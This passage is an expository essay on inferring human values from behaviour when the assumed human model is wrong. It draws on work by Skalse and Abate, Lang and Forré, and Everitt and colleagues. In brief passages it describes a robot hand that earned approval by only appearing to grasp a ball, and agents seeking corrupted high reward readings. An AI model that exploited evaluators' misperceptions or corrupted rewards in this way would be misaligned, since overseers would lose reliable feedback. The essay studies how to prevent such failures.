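To do better, a designer has to assume something about how people choose, and the assumption may exclude the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's tastes in restaurants from the routes they walked. Evans's group allowed six planners. Some of the simulated walkers kept to their plans, while others set out for a vegetarian café and gave in when they passed a doughnut shop. The method worked well, but none of the planners was anti-rational. Even with only six, some results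 were of the form "either she makes many random errors or she doesn't foresee her own temptation".

How close does the assumed planner have to be? Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, consider an algorithm that assumes one behavioural model, $f$, while the person follows another, $g$. With unlimited data, the algorithm settles on a reward function $R_h$ that explains the behaviour by its own lights:

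$$f(R_h) = g(R^*),$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward function. They then measure how far apart $R_h$ and $R^*$ can be, on their scale of disagreement from 0 to 1.

| What the model gets slightly wrong | Possible distance between inferred and true reward |
|---|---|
| How often the person takes each action | Arbitrarily close to 1 |
| The person's discount rate | At least arbitrarily close to 0.5 |
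| Where actions lead | At least arbitrarily close to 0.5 |
| How reliably the person picks the better option, $\beta$ | None |

At a distance of 0.5, the two reward functions are almost unrelated. The results hold however small the mistake is, and they cover the noisy models that most researchers use. The mistake in the last row is harmless because a wrong $\beta$ only rescales the rewards.

The discount rate causes trouble through potential shaping, as it did in the chain of door, desk and window. In that example, the woman discounts at 0.9 and the desk route is better by 0.6. A robot that assumes a rate of 0.89 could infer that reaching the desk is worth 90.04 to her, going from the desk to the window is worth −96, and going straight to the window is worth 4. At 0.89, these values also make the desk route better by 0.6, so they fit her behaviour perfectly. At her actual rate of 0.9, they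 make the direct route better by 0.36. Researchers' estimates of how people discount the future differ by far more than the robot's error of 0.01.

The example depends on enormous rewards that nearly cancel. If the robot can assume that every reward is between -5 and 5, a mistake of 0.01 in the discount rate changes the desk route's lead by at most 0.05, and the robot still gets the answer right. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate reward functions could avoid some of their results, but point out that the designer must then be sure the true one hasn't been excluded.

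The first row of the table also looks worse than it is. Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and the window is worth 0.01 more to the woman than the desk, so that she sits there 50.5% of the time. If the robot's figure is one percentage point too low, it infers that the desk is worth 0.01 more. The measure ignores the strength of preferences, so it counts this as a complete reversal, but if the robot put her chair by the desk, she would lose only 0.01 a minute.

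*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) is more optimistic. It also proves that a tiny error in the human model can produce a large error in the inferred reward, but only through a contrived construction that it describes as unlikely in practice. Under further assumptions, the reward error is at most proportional to the model error. In its experiments across several biases and environments, the inferred rewards consistently improved as the assumed model came closer to the real behaviour.

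Skalse and Abate object that that paper measures error by the ordinary distance between lists of numbers. By this measure, a reward function is far from 100 times itself, although the two rank all options the same way, and a reward function with very small values is close to its negative, which ranks them in reverse. They also object that the paper assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. These are good reasons to distrust the proportional bound as a guarantee, but not to dismiss the experiments, which suggest that better models of people usually help.

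According to *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, researchers should probably give up on inferring values from behaviour if they can't prevent small modelling errors from causing large errors in the inferred values. The approach is attractive because recordings of ordinary behaviour are far more plentiful than answers to questions. Researchers could learn the planner from data instead of guessing it, but Skalse notes that those who tried this in 2019 by learning the planner and the rewards in separate steps ran into serious practical difficulties.

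### Modelling what the evaluator believes

People also make mistakes because they misjudge what happened. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators watching the video approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such feedback based on what the evaluator believed she saw. Her approval is then correctly treated as evidence that she values grasping the ball.

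Their evaluator has a list of features she cares about, each with a weight. The true value of an outcome is the weighted sum of the features it really has, and her score is the weighted sum of the features she believes it has. In one of their examples, she scores four blocks of computer code. This table uses their features, with scores invented to show the calculation.

| Code block | Vulnerability she sees | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Her score |
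|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Fourth | 0 (there is one) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An algorithm that assumes she notices everything can solve for all four weights. It infers −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity, 1 for validity and 0 for a vulnerability. These weights reproduce every score exactly, but an agent that relied on them would not avoid writing insecure code. The behavioural model was too restrictive, because it left only one candidate set of weights and that set was wrong.

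An algorithm that knows she missed the vulnerability infers the same first three weights but learns nothing about the fourth, the weight on vulnerabilities. Even a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits her scores, so the algorithm should be cautious. One more piece of code can remove the need for caution. Suppose she gives −4 to a fifth block, which is valid but has a vulnerability that she notices. A vulnerability must then be worth −5 to her, and the algorithm can also correct her mistaken score for the fourth block to −4.

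Nobody knows exactly what an evaluator believes, so Lang and Forré weaken the requirement. One belief model covers another if, for every reward function the second allows, the first allows one that matches it in the true value of every outcome and in the feedback it predicts. A model that covers the evaluator's real one always includes her true values among its candidates. It may leave more ambiguity than the real model, but if it leaves none, the algorithm recovers her values correctly without knowing her real beliefs.

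In a small worked example, a robot hand has to press a button, and the evaluator watches from an angle that makes some mirror-image scenes look alike. She doesn't care which way round the scene is. A model that lists the mirror images separately but requires their rewards to be equal covers her own model and leaves no ambiguity. If the designer drops that requirement, the wider model still covers hers, but it also allows a reward of 1 for pressing in one scene and −1 for pressing in its mirror image. These rewards cancel out from her viewpoint, so her feedback can't rule them out, and a cautious agent would have to guard against them.

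For real evaluators, Lang and Forré suggest taking the list of features from inside a large general-purpose AI model. They hope that the concepts people use are weighted sums of these features, as some research on the insides of language models suggests. They have not tested this proposal in experiments. We can't tell from the scores whether a model of the evaluator covers the real one, since the algorithm that assumed perfect eyesight also fitted every score.

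### Modest assumptions that no behaviour can confirm

The designer may not need an accurate planner. If a person falls short of the best policy by at most $t$, a robot that copies her in the same environment also falls short by at most $t$.

Kim and colleagues extend this idea to several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on their error. Suppose the way a mixture of the demonstrators divides its time differs from that of the truly best policy by a total of 0.05, and their declared limits, averaged with the same weights, come to 0.02. Then the truly best policy is within 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 of optimal under every remaining reward function. They also construct cases where this sum is arbitrarily small but methods that assume noisy choices, or that rank the demonstrators, still have substantial error. A rough limit on the size of people's mistakes can therefore be more useful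 than a detailed but wrong account of their form.

Some assumptions of this kind carry over to new environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal. If one reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment, the learned reward function transfers about as well as the expert does, apart from an error that shrinks with more data. This result wouldn't cover a woman who chooses sensibly in the study and badly in the kitchen, unless a single reward function close to the true one explained her choices in both rooms.

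No recording can confirm any of these limits. In the table of five descriptions, the woman who values her own habits never makes a mistake, while the woman who values breaking them makes the worst possible choice at every step. They behave identically, so their behaviour is compatible with both the smallest and the largest value of $t$. Asking her how often she errs doesn't help, because her answer is more behaviour that a planner has to explain. Mindermann and Armstrong call the missing premises normative assumptions, and compare their result to Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

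A designer can reasonably dismiss the woman who always does the opposite of what she wants, but dismissing only her achieves little. In the example with $a$ and $b$, lowering $t$ from 2 to 1.9 lowers the largest regret from 1 to 0.97. The robot becomes much safer only if the designer is willing to say that mistakes are fairly small, and the cost of being wrong about that is uneven:

| Error the robot assumes | Largest regret if she never errs | If she errs by up to 0.5 | If she errs by up to 2 |
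|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a robot assumes that human error is at most 0.5, it calculates that its regret can't exceed 0.4, but its actual regret could be four times that if the assumption is wrong. Making no assumption about the error keeps the robot's guarantee valid, but the robot then makes no use of the person's advice, which may be correct.

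A single limit on error also fits badly when people are right about most things and very wrong about a few. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that observed rewards are always close to the true ones, but rejected this because all their examples violate it. In the shower example, the observed reward is at its maximum while the true reward may be zero. They instead assume that the designers have made some states safe and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt, though the rewards in those states can be wrong by any amount.

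Even then, an agent that maximises its expected true reward can come close to the largest possible regret. Choosing at random among the many states with high readings can be safer. If 100 states have high readings and two of those readings, including the highest, are false, an agent that chooses at random ends up in a state with a false reading 2% of the time, while an agent that seeks the highest reading always does. Random choice works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, which the agent also can't learn from the readings.

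People make assumptions like these about each other all the time. Mindermann and Armstrong observe that people often agree about which choices are mistakes, which would be impossible if they relied on behaviour and simplicity alone. A designer could use those shared judgements. Most people would accept a small $t$ for where a woman likes to sit, but fewer would accept the same $t$ for how she invests her savings. Manski's law of decreasing credibility applies here as it did to silent voters, except that a pollster could in principle go back and ask the voters.
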